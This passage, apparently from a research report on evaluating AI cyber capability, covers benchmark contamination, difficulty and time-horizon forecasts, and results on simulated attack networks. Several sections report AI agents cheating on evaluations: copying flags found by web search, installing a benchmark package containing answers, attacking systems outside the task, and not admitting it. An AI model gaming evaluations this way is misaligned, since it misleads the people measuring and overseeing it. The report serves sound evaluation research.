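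Smaller studies are even less informative. *SEC-bench* (2025) compared 15 repair tasks from before the cutoff with 15 from after it. GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the newer tasks and Claude 3 Haiku scored 6.7 points lower, a difference of one task in each case. *PentestEval* (2025) found no consistent advantage for older flaws, but its comparison group mixes newly published flaws with ones that were never public.

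These results make large-scale recall unlikely for tasks based on real flaws, at least for the models tested. They provide little evidence about CTF challenges. Wang and colleagues point out that the reasoning needed to reproduce the flaws they study is not publicly available, whereas a CTF write-up contains the reasoning needed to solve the challenge.

Evaluators can also test directly whether models remember the answers. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), which studies whether agents can tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms, gave three models only the name of each test case and asked for the answer. They were right 50–52% of the time, no better than guessing. The models therefore did not recall the answers from the names alone, though they might still recall them from the code.

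### Rewritten challenges

If a model relies on memory, changing a challenge's appearance should hurt its performance. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 challenges from Cybench and InterCode, a beginners' benchmark. They automatically rewrote the programs without changing their behavior, then ran 13 model configurations five times on every version.

| Version | Success rate |
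|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| All names in the code replaced | 97.3% |
| Redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments added | 64.0% |
| Names replaced and redundant code added | 55.7% |
| Code scrambled and compressed | 28.4% |

The fall from 98% to 64% equals 3.3 logits of extra difficulty, but it isn't good evidence of contamination. The models made nearly twice as many tool calls on the version with redundant code, and 97.9% of all failures came from reaching the 200,000-token limit. The rewritten challenges took longer to solve, which would also hurt an agent that had never seen the originals.

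The scrambled version is more informative because the flags presumably stayed the same, so a model that had memorised one could still have submitted it. Three of the 16 challenges stayed easy because they only require running a program, and they account for most of the 28% success rate. On the other 13, the models succeeded about one time in eight. They had probably memorised few of the flags, although a model might not submit a flag that it couldn't verify.

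A fairer test would apply the same rewrites to unpublished challenges and measure whether success falls further on the published ones. Xiao and Cheng make a similar correction for question-and-answer benchmarks by subtracting the drop that a clean model shows. They do this because paraphrasing alone lowered the scores of clean models by about 21 points on HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible ending to a passage.

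The study checked its method on 74 models that other researchers had trained under known conditions. After the correction, models trained on the test questions scored 18.7 points higher on the original questions than on the paraphrases. For models trained only on legitimate practice questions, the difference was −1.2 points. Among 47 public models, the rankings on original and paraphrased questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. Only three of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed an unusual advantage on both of the study's checks.

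Contamination seems to have raised scores by similar amounts for models of about the same age, which is good news for ranking them against each other. But shared contamination still makes tasks look too easy on a difficulty scale, and Xiao and Cheng's method cannot detect it. Exposure also differs most between models of different generations. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites evidence that leaked answers help larger models more, in which case rankings could change as well. Neither source establishes how much this matters for security agents.

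### Live competitions

Challenges in a live competition have no published solutions yet. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five competitions in 2025, combining three models with two scaffolds. The agents shared one team account, and the system forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge, so they barely affected the contest. With three attempts per challenge, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges on average. They solved 14.4% of those in NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023.

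The gap is about 0.9 logits, but Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty. They consider the two sets broadly comparable because CTFtime, a website that lists competitions, gives the events similar weights. Those weights are a crude measure, and the live challenges could well have been harder, since NYU CTF Bench comes from a student competition and the live events included SekaiCTF, one of Cybench's sources. The three models finished in the same order on both sets.

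Two further experiments by Lee and colleagues kept the challenges the same. When they gave one scaffold a web search tool, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them, once by installing the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags. Some of the gain may have come from legitimate searches, since people also look up techniques during competitions.

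In the other experiment, Lee and colleagues told agents to use only their own reasoning and no prior knowledge of the challenge. The agents' success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. Lee and colleagues attribute much of this drop to memorised solutions, but the instruction may also have discouraged agents from using legitimate knowledge. With 360 results in each condition, the drop is only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the results as independent.

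### How often agents look up answers

Estimates of cheating on Cybench vary widely. Hamin and Edelman found that at least 0.3% of all runs succeeded through cheating. *Every Model Cheats* cites an earlier audit that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), but reports 78 of 210 (37%) in its own tests.

Part of the difference comes from what each audit counted. Hamin and Edelman's percentage includes failed runs, which lowers it. *Every Model Cheats* gave its 22 models a search tool and, in the basic condition, no rule against using it to find solutions. It also counted any search for the name of the challenge or competition as cheating, even if the agent found no solution. Some of the 78 agents might have succeeded anyway.

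Results with stricter instructions suggest that many would have. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of 23 challenges under the basic instructions, but only eight of those passes were clean. When the instructions prohibited cheating, it solved 20 cleanly. Across all models, the treatment of cheated passes changes the apparent difficulty:

| Treatment | Average success rate | Difficulty compared with the last row |
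|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions, cheated passes count as successes | 41.5% | 0.2 logits easier |
| Basic instructions, cheated passes count as failures | 26.1% | 0.5 logits harder |
| Cheating prohibited, only clean passes count | 36.0% | – |

Counting cheated passes as failures can distort the difficulty scale more than counting them as passes. An evaluator would do better to rerun those attempts without access to solutions. Leaving those results blank takes less work, but it may bias the estimates if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck.

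Models also try to cheat on tasks outside Cybench. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat on its cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and include attacks on systems outside the task as well as searches for solutions. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, so an evaluator can't correct for cheating by assuming it rises with ability.

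### What the remedies cost

No single remedy closes every route:

| Remedy | Recall from training | Search during the test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network access | No effect | Prevents it | Also blocks legitimate research |
| Instructions against cheating | Uncertain | Reduces it | Some agents ignore them |
| Checking transcripts | Rarely detects it | Detects much of it | Takes time and misses cases |
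| Changing the required answer | Prevents use of a memorised answer | Prevents copying | Old solutions still give hints |
| Held-out tasks | Prevents it while they stay private | Prevents it while they stay private | Outsiders cannot check them |
| Fresh tasks | Prevents it at first | Prevents it at first | No solve history |

Cutting off network access is the simplest way to stop an agent from searching for published solutions during a task. However, it changes the task, because a security professional can normally look up documentation. An evaluator could put the relevant manuals inside the test environment, but would have to decide in advance what an agent might need.

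Telling agents not to cheat takes almost no effort. In *Every Model Cheats*, a simple prohibition reduced the share of tasks on which agents tried to cheat from 33% to 19%, and a detailed warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced it to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed at least one challenge by cheating under the strictest wording, and seven models looked for answers in the test environment, which they had not done before.

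Checking transcripts takes much more work. The same study used a language model, a program that searched for suspicious actions, and human reviewers to examine 1,518 runs. The language model alone tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. Asking agents whether they cheated can't replace checking transcripts, since AISI found that they did not reliably admit it and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Recall from training is even harder to spot, because a remembered solution can look just like a good idea.

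Some benchmarks make old answers useless. The kernel benchmark changes the target value on every run, so an agent cannot submit a value from a published exploit. CWE-bench uses newly planted flaws, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues check that the published fix for each project's original flaw does not pass. Evaluators can also avoid well-documented sources. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) mentions one evaluation that excluded Hack The Box because so many of its write-ups are public. However, evaluators who avoid these sources lose good write-ups that help confirm that a task can be solved.

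Held-out tasks offer stronger protection, but outsiders cannot check them for faulty graders. Running a commercial model also usually means sending the tasks to the developer's servers, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to train on them.

The eleven agents' scores on CWE-bench's public and private tasks had a mean absolute difference of 2.7 percentage points. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured this gap at release, before any model could have trained on the public solutions, so it is a baseline for measuring later drift rather than a test of contamination. Such drift is quite likely now that the public tasks' solutions are online.

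An evaluator could detect only large drift from a single agent's scores. Suppose a future agent would pass 65% of attempts without recalling any answers, but it recalls the answers to 30% of the public tasks. Its public score would rise by about 10 points, which is only twice the standard error of the difference between an agent's two scores, so the evaluator could barely distinguish the rise from chance.

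Unlike older tasks, new ones have no published solutions, but their difficulty is also unknown. A live competition supplies human results within days, although these increasingly reflect help from AI. The competition also happens only once, so Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals.

Old agents can supply the solve history that new tasks lack. An evaluator can keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and the copy's training data cannot include challenges written after it was saved. Running the copy on each new batch of tasks, with the same scaffold and no network access, can link those tasks to the existing difficulty scale. The evaluator would need several such models of different strengths, because a model that fails every new task gives only a lower bound on their difficulty.

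## Whether difficulty scales support forecasts of cyber capability

Evaluators can measure how fast agents are improving with a difficulty scale that stays fixed over time. They can extrapolate the trend to estimate when agents will complete tasks they fail today. Forecasts of Rasch ability are hard to interpret, because few people outside psychometrics know what a gain of two logits means. Most forecasts of cyber capability therefore use the time horizon, which expresses ability in hours of human work.

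### From a success curve to a time horizon

The time horizon follows from the Rasch model, ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b, once we assume that each doubling of a task's human time t adds the same amount of difficulty, β logits. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so we can write b = β × log₂ t and get

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β × log₂ t

An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which P is one half. The left side is then zero, so

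h₅₀ = 2^(θ / β)

For any other chance of success q, the horizon is

h_q = 2^((θ − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β)

Take an agent with θ = 3.54 and β = 0.6, with human time in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2^5.9, or about 60 minutes:

| Human time of the task | 12 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of success | 80% | 50% | 23% | 8% |

This agent's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon. The ratio depends heavily on the slope, β. It would be 11 at β = 0.4 and 3.3 at β = 0.8, so studies that use different thresholds are hard to compare unless they also report β. Nguyen and Fithian report that, on 11 of 12 measures, a single β for all agents predicted held-out results better than METR's separate β for each agent.

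Basing difficulty on an outside measure, human time, removes the arbitrary zero and unit of a Rasch fit. It also lets two laboratories compare horizons without sharing tasks or agents, provided an hour of human time means the same thing in both. Nguyen and Fithian call the general approach "capability anchoring" and mention an older example, the Lexile Framework for reading.

A drawback of measuring difficulty by human completion time is that all one-hour tasks get the same difficulty. A 50% horizon therefore describes an average over a population of tasks, and a different population could give a different horizon. It doesn't mean that each attempt at a task of that length has a 50% chance of success. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the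 rest.

These calculations do not use release dates. The trend comes from separately fitting a straight line to log₂ h against release date, which gives a doubling time D. A forecast m months ahead multiplies the horizon by 2^(m / D).

### Three studies of security horizons

Peters, Lyptus Research and AISI have each estimated time horizons for security tasks:

| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI |
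|---|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | May 2026 |
| Human times | Mostly estimated, with AI help | Ten security professionals took part | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts |
| Limit per attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTF challenges | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Success threshold | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Best models' horizon | 6 minutes | 3.1–3.2 hours | At the limit of what the suite can measure |
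| Doubling time | About 5 months | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026 |

Peters combined five datasets with 552 tasks. Of these, 462 take people ten minutes or less: 200 very short terminal tasks that Peters wrote, 162 requests to turn plain English into a command, and 100 beginners' CTF challenges from InterCode. The longer tasks all came from 50 NYU CTF Bench challenges and the 40 in Cybench. Only Cybench had recorded times. For the other datasets, Peters, a software engineer, timed some tasks or estimated their length, and used Claude 4 Opus to help estimate others, relying on it more for longer tasks.

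Nine models made one attempt at each task, except that Peters assigned GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero on all CTF challenges. The trend uses seven of the nine, none of them released between March 2022 and June 2024. An exponential curve fits the seven closely (R² = 0.94), but a close fit is not very surprising with so few models and such a large rise in ability. The trend excludes o4-mini, a small model, because Peters had not classed it as state of the art. Its horizon was slightly longer than those of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference Peters attributes mainly to chance.

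By November 2025, Peters was planning a better study with Jack Payne. It would use three to five runs per task, time estimates from a security professional, and tasks based on real vulnerabilities as well as CTF challenges.

The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research followed METR's method with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In his newsletter *Import AI 452*, Jack Clark reports horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both were above the trend since 2019 and the steeper trend since 2024.

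*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran the tasks it had failed with a larger budget of 10 million tokens. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate.

Part of the rise probably came from the second attempt. With two independent attempts, an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task when each attempt has a 29% chance. If β is 0.6, this would lengthen a 3.1-hour horizon to 8.6 hours. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so the actual effect is smaller, but it could still be substantial. Rerunning the same failures with the original 2 million tokens would measure this effect.

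AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any one model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model drives the trend. But this range doesn't account for future models, which can shift the estimate much more. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI considers it unclear whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

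AISI also calculated that METR's 80% horizons for software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The similarity to the doubling time for security tasks suggests that security skill and software skill are improving together, although METR's suite includes some security tasks.

### Carrying Peters's trend to February 2026

The newest model in Peters's study dates from June 2025, and the two leading models in the Lyptus study from February 2026. Eight months at 5 months per doubling turns 6 minutes into

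6 × 2^(8 / 5) ≈ 18 minutes

Lyptus measured a little over three hours, about ten times what Peters's trend predicted, so the trend failed badly as a forecast of the number Lyptus would publish.

Faster progress is unlikely to explain the whole error. To go from 6 minutes to over three hours in eight months, horizons would have had to double five times, or once every 1.6 months. On Lyptus's trend since 2024, they grew only 2.6-fold in eight months. Extending that trend back from February 2026 puts the best models of June 2025 at about 71 minutes, twelve times Peters's figure for the same month. The true gap is probably smaller, because the February models were above the trend line.

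AISI's results also suggest that Peters's horizons were too short from the start. AISI puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Peters's trend implies a 50% horizon of 9 minutes for that month, but an agent's 50% horizon must be longer than its 80% horizon. If β is 0.6, Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon would be about 80 minutes, not far from the roughly 100 minutes that Lyptus's trend implies.

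The scale of human time is a likely cause of the gap. Peters used Cybench's first solve times, and used Cybench tasks as reference points when estimating the lengths of NYU CTF Bench challenges. The bias in first solve times could account for the entire gap. The online summary of the Lyptus study lists seven benchmarks, including Peters's five, and mostly gives those five longer human times than Peters did.

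The test conditions differed as well. Peters stopped agents after 25 tool calls on the longer challenges, so even an agent with the necessary skill could not complete a task that needed 40. The tasks in Lyptus's two additional benchmarks may also have been easier or harder for agents than Peters's tasks of the same length.

To check whether progress also sped up, we need results on unchanged tasks, where errors in human time cancel out. Peters cites two benchmarks on which OpenAI tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. At 5 months per doubling, horizons should grow by 0.6 doublings in three months. With β = 0.6, that raises the log-odds of success on every task by 0.36:

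| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Prediction for November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known web vulnerabilities) | 40% | 49% | 80% |
| OpenAI's internal CTF challenges | 27% | 35% | 76% |

The actual gains were 1.8 and 2.1 logits, five or six times the prediction. Some of this may come from a better scaffold or larger budget, and three months between two models is a short period for judging a trend. Still, Peters's trend seems to have started too low and to have risen too slowly in late 2025.

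The shape of the difficulty scale could have added to the error. Peters's 6-minute horizon lies within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer software tasks are hardly more difficult for agents, but nobody has tested whether the same is true of security tasks.

Models that both studies tested would allow a cleaner comparison. Lyptus covers models back to 2019, so there is probably overlap. If o3, for instance, had a horizon of 6 minutes in Peters's set-up and 60 minutes in Lyptus's, the tenfold difference would come entirely from the human times, tasks and test conditions. Recalculating Lyptus's results with Peters's human times would show how much of the difference was due to the times alone.

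### Trends within one suite

AISI's suite avoids most of these problems because AISI keeps the token cap fixed to make results comparable over time. AISI does not present its trend as a prediction, but we can extrapolate it. Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. From there, the 8-month doubling time gives a horizon of 32 minutes for May 2026, and the 4.7-month doubling time gives 52 minutes.

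By May, GPT-5.5 solved five of the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The forecasts were therefore far too low, and in this case a change of budget cannot explain the error. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend, and six tasks is a small sample, but the error is so large that these reservations hardly matter.

Even without such jumps, long-range forecasts are very sensitive to the doubling time. Here is what each published estimate implies for a 50% horizon of 3.15 hours in February 2026:

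| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2027 | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months (Lyptus, since 2019) | 7 hours | 17 hours |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 9 hours | 25 hours |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | 14 hours | 58 hours |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 18 hours | 110 hours |

The two-year forecasts differ by a factor of more than six. The choice of starting year alone changes Lyptus's two-year forecast more than threefold, since both of its doubling times come from the same study. A shorter window reflects recent conditions better but contains fewer models.

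### When agents outgrow the suite

To find the point where an agent's success falls to one half, the fit needs tasks that the agent fails. An agent that solves everything has no finite horizon estimate, for the same reason that a task no agent solves has no finite difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts six 10-hour tasks once each and solves them all. With β fixed at 0.6, the likelihoods are:

| Candidate 50% horizon | Chance of solving each task | Likelihood of six successes |
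|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50% | 0.02 |
| 40 hours | 77% | 0.21 |
| 160 hours | 92% | 0.59 |
| 640 hours | 97% | 0.85 |

When an agent solves all six tasks, the likelihood keeps rising as the assumed horizon increases, so no finite horizon fits best. Six successes would be less than 5% likely if the horizon were below about 16.5 hours, so the evaluator can report 16.5 hours as a lower bound but has no upper bound. More runs on the same six tasks add little, because even if the agent always solves them, its success rate on other tasks of that length could be as low as 61%.

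Faulty tasks are a further problem when agents solve nearly every task. If an agent solves every long task and fails only short ones with broken graders, the fitted success curve may not fall with task length, in which case it gives no meaningful horizon.

AISI caps its tests at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate horizons. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and there are few timed expert attempts at the longest tasks. The cap lets AISI measure the best models, but it makes the horizon depend partly on how efficiently a model uses tokens. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges and thinks performance would keep improving beyond that. The capped trend may therefore be a reasonable guide to relative progress, but it underestimates what someone could do with more tokens.

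METR has had the same ceiling problem with software tasks. It enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but the suite was nearly saturated by the time of its February progress report. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

When longer tasks are added to a suite, older models need to be re-estimated on the new suite, or the trend will mix results from two suites. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some very old ones would have needed a different scaffold. The new time horizon estimates were mostly within the old confidence intervals, and METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random noise.

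METR published a larger revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. It concerns skills relevant to AI research, not security. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

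Besides a horizon chart, the update by Kinniment and colleagues includes appendices on difficulty estimation and human baselines, diagnostics for time horizons, and a statistical model called MCI. Diagnostics matter more as tasks get longer, because the relationship between log human time and agent difficulty may not stay close to linear. If it flattens, horizons will rise sharply with little gain in ability, and if it steepens, they will appear to stall. A straight-line fit would not reveal either change, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time.

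A security suite with longer tasks would need the same check and enough tasks at each length. Adding six 40-hour tasks would raise AISI's ceiling, but the next strong model could reach the new ceiling within months.

### Trends without new human timings

Timing experts on 40-hour tasks is expensive, so some researchers estimate trends from agents' results and either reuse existing human times or use none. Liu and colleagues took the strongest model in each two-month release window and converted its ability to human time with the BRIDGE method. The 50% horizon doubled about every 6 months and had reached roughly two hours. The 80% horizon was under one hour and doubled at a similar rate.

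The estimates change little when results are missing. When Liu and colleagues randomly removed half of the results and refitted the model, the rank correlation between the new and original estimates was 0.97 for difficulty and 0.99 for ability. This suggests that evaluators don't need to run every model on every task to track a trend.

Liu and colleagues' doubling time is only partly independent of METR's, although they present it as independent support. Their calibration relies on METR's human times, and they justify the linear relationship between difficulty and log human time partly by METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. Their calculation does add evidence that ability, estimated from a wider set of tasks, rises steadily over time.

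For security, the conversion from difficulty to human time is the weak point. If each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the time humans need for security tasks by 1.8 instead of BRIDGE's 2.26, the same gains in ability would double the horizon every 8.3 months instead of every 6. Cybench is the only security benchmark that Liu and colleagues added to METR's tasks, so their trend mostly describes work outside security.

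*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not use human times to set its scale. Liu and colleagues describe the index as a form of IRT in which the "items" are whole benchmarks. It estimates one difficulty per benchmark and one ability per model by finding the values that best fit the published scores. Models that appear on several benchmarks link them, as anchors link two suites. When models reach the ceiling of one benchmark, a harder one can extend the scale without anyone timing a task.

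The resulting abilities correlate with METR's horizons and show a broadly similar trend, but rankings of individual models can differ. The index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while BRIDGE put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of it, and Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the benchmarks differed. A drawback for security forecasts is that the index treats a whole benchmark as one item, so it cannot show which security tasks will become feasible next. Its scores are also harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, because its units have no meaning outside the index.

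A general index could also hide differences between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Developers have focused on programming and mathematics, and computers can check the answers, which makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). Flags and crashes are just as easy to check, so progress on CTF and exploit tasks may well have sped up for the same reason. AI may be improving more slowly at security work that can't be checked automatically.

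Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection to all such trends. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, require an interval scale, on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is such a scale. For example, if difficulty in logits rises linearly with log time, results that grow exponentially in hours grow only linearly in logits.

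This is a strong objection to calling progress "exponential" in any deep sense, but it matters less for many practical forecasts. Whether an agent will solve half of a given set of tasks by a given date doesn't depend on the choice of axis. The scale is only a tool for making the prediction, which can be checked against the result.

### Forecasts made in advance

The tests above apply trends to results that were already known. Forecasts published before the results are stronger evidence, because the forecaster could not adjust the starting point or time window to fit them.

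Peters's July 2025 forecast suggested that a 6-minute security horizon could grow to a full week in a little over five years, or around late 2030. If a full week means 168 hours, Lyptus's figures move that date up to late 2028. Most of the shift comes from the higher starting level, so changing the human-time scale can move a forecast by years.

Cotra's forecast for software tasks is more precise. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher estimate in case the faster recent trend continued. By 5 March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and revised the guess to over 100 hours.

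The horizon estimate alone would not have justified such a large revision. Cotra's median implied growth from five hours to about seven by February, and seven hours is within Opus 4.6's confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecast of 24 hours had a larger problem, since it was above the 16-hour limit of METR's suite at the time. Without longer tasks, METR could have shown that the forecast was too high, but could hardly have distinguished 24 hours from 100.

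A forecaster can avoid this by predicting success on specific tasks. For example, no agent solved 20 of the CWE-bench tasks. The lower bound on the difficulty of these tasks is about 2 logits above the top agents' ability if repeated attempts are independent, and about 0.5 logits above it if repeated attempts always have the same outcome. With β = 0.6 and a doubling time of 4.7 to 5.7 months, agents would need 16 to 19 months to reach a 50% success rate on a task at the 2-logit bound, and four to five months on a task at the 0.5-logit bound.

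Both dates are the earliest the trend allows, because the tasks may be much harder than the lower bounds on their difficulty. The value of β for CWE-bench is also a guess, because that benchmark has no human times. Anyone with access to the private tasks could check such a forecast by running the next generation of agents with the same scaffold and one-hour limit. The results would also improve the difficulty estimates for the next forecast.

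## Whether graded tasks predict performance against realistic targets

CWE-bench gives agents an hour for each task. A real attack on an organisation may take dozens of steps over several days, and the attacker first has to work out which machines matter. AISI's cyber ranges simulate whole networks but still allow repeated runs. AISI also tests many of the same models on short CTF challenges, so its results show how far ability on short tasks predicts success on long operations.

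### Two ranges in spring 2026

The Last Ones is the simulated company network from the first section, with a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take roughly 20 hours of expert work. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert.

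AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It never completed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the IT part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

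Results on the short tasks fit these results quite well. The first version of Mythos Preview solved expert-level CTF challenges in 73% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 71.4%. Both completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so the range is about 1.8 logits harder than a typical expert-level challenge for either model. However, two models of nearly equal ability are not enough to estimate how fast range results improve as ability rises, and with ten range runs per model, each estimate of the gap has a standard error of at least 0.7 logits.

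Human time gives a different prediction. Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.2 hours. With β = 0.6, as in the previous section, the model should complete a 20-hour task about 17% of the time. It failed all ten of its runs, which is consistent with the prediction because ten independent runs would all fail about 16% of the time. GPT-5.3 Codex did worse than predicted. Its horizon of 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens implies a 36% success rate, but it failed all ten runs that AISI gave it with that budget, which would happen only 1% of the time if runs were independent.

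That isn't enough to conclude that long operations are harder for agents than we would expect from the time humans take. The 10.5-hour figure partly reflects second attempts, and The Last Ones may be a task that GPT-5.3 Codex always fails.

### How small gains grow along a chain

Success on a whole operation can rise much faster than success on its parts. Suppose an operation has 32 steps, and an agent must pass every one without a second try:

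| Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 95% to 99% looks like a minor improvement on a suite of short tasks, where both scores are near the maximum, but it can almost quadruple the chance of completing a long operation in which every step must succeed. Real agents can retry a failed step or find a way round it, so one failure is less likely to end the operation than this calculation assumes.

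Mythos Preview's results fit the simple model only roughly. It completed 3 of 10 runs, which implies a 96% chance of passing each step if all steps are equally hard. At that rate, the average run would have covered 18 steps, but it covered 22. Later steps may be harder than earlier ones, although ten runs are too few to rule out chance.

Irregular found small differences of this kind between two OpenAI models. On short network-attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On short tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, they averaged 100% and 85%. The two models differed more on AISI's next range than most readers would have predicted from these scores.

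### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted route for the agent to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

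| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before.

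AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A public user might therefore get less help from Astra than from Sol, even though Astra is more capable.

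Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further conditions. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but no login credentials, so the runs tested moving through a network more than breaking into one. The models had no internet access. The network had automated security controls but no security team, cloud systems or real users. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

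### Why a few ranges do not make a scale

AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but, as Thesis9 points out, cannot say how much harder. An IRT fit could not measure the gap either, because that requires agents that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on each range, and none of the three models did that on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs show only that its true success rate is probably above 78%, which would put its ability at least 1.3 logits above the range's difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures give a bound in the other direction.

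The other problem is the small number of ranges, which more runs wouldn't solve. In May, AISI left its two ranges out of its time-horizon estimates because there were so few. Suppose the difficulty of ranges with the same human time varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. After testing three of them, an evaluator could estimate the average difficulty of such ranges with a standard error of about 0.9 logits. If the statistical model then predicted a 50% success rate on a fourth range, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 97%.

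Scoring steps gets more information from each run. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps of The Last Ones form nine milestones. Like the checkpoints in a CTF challenge, the milestones violate the independence assumption if each one counts as a separate task. An evaluator can avoid this by counting only the milestones that a run reached:

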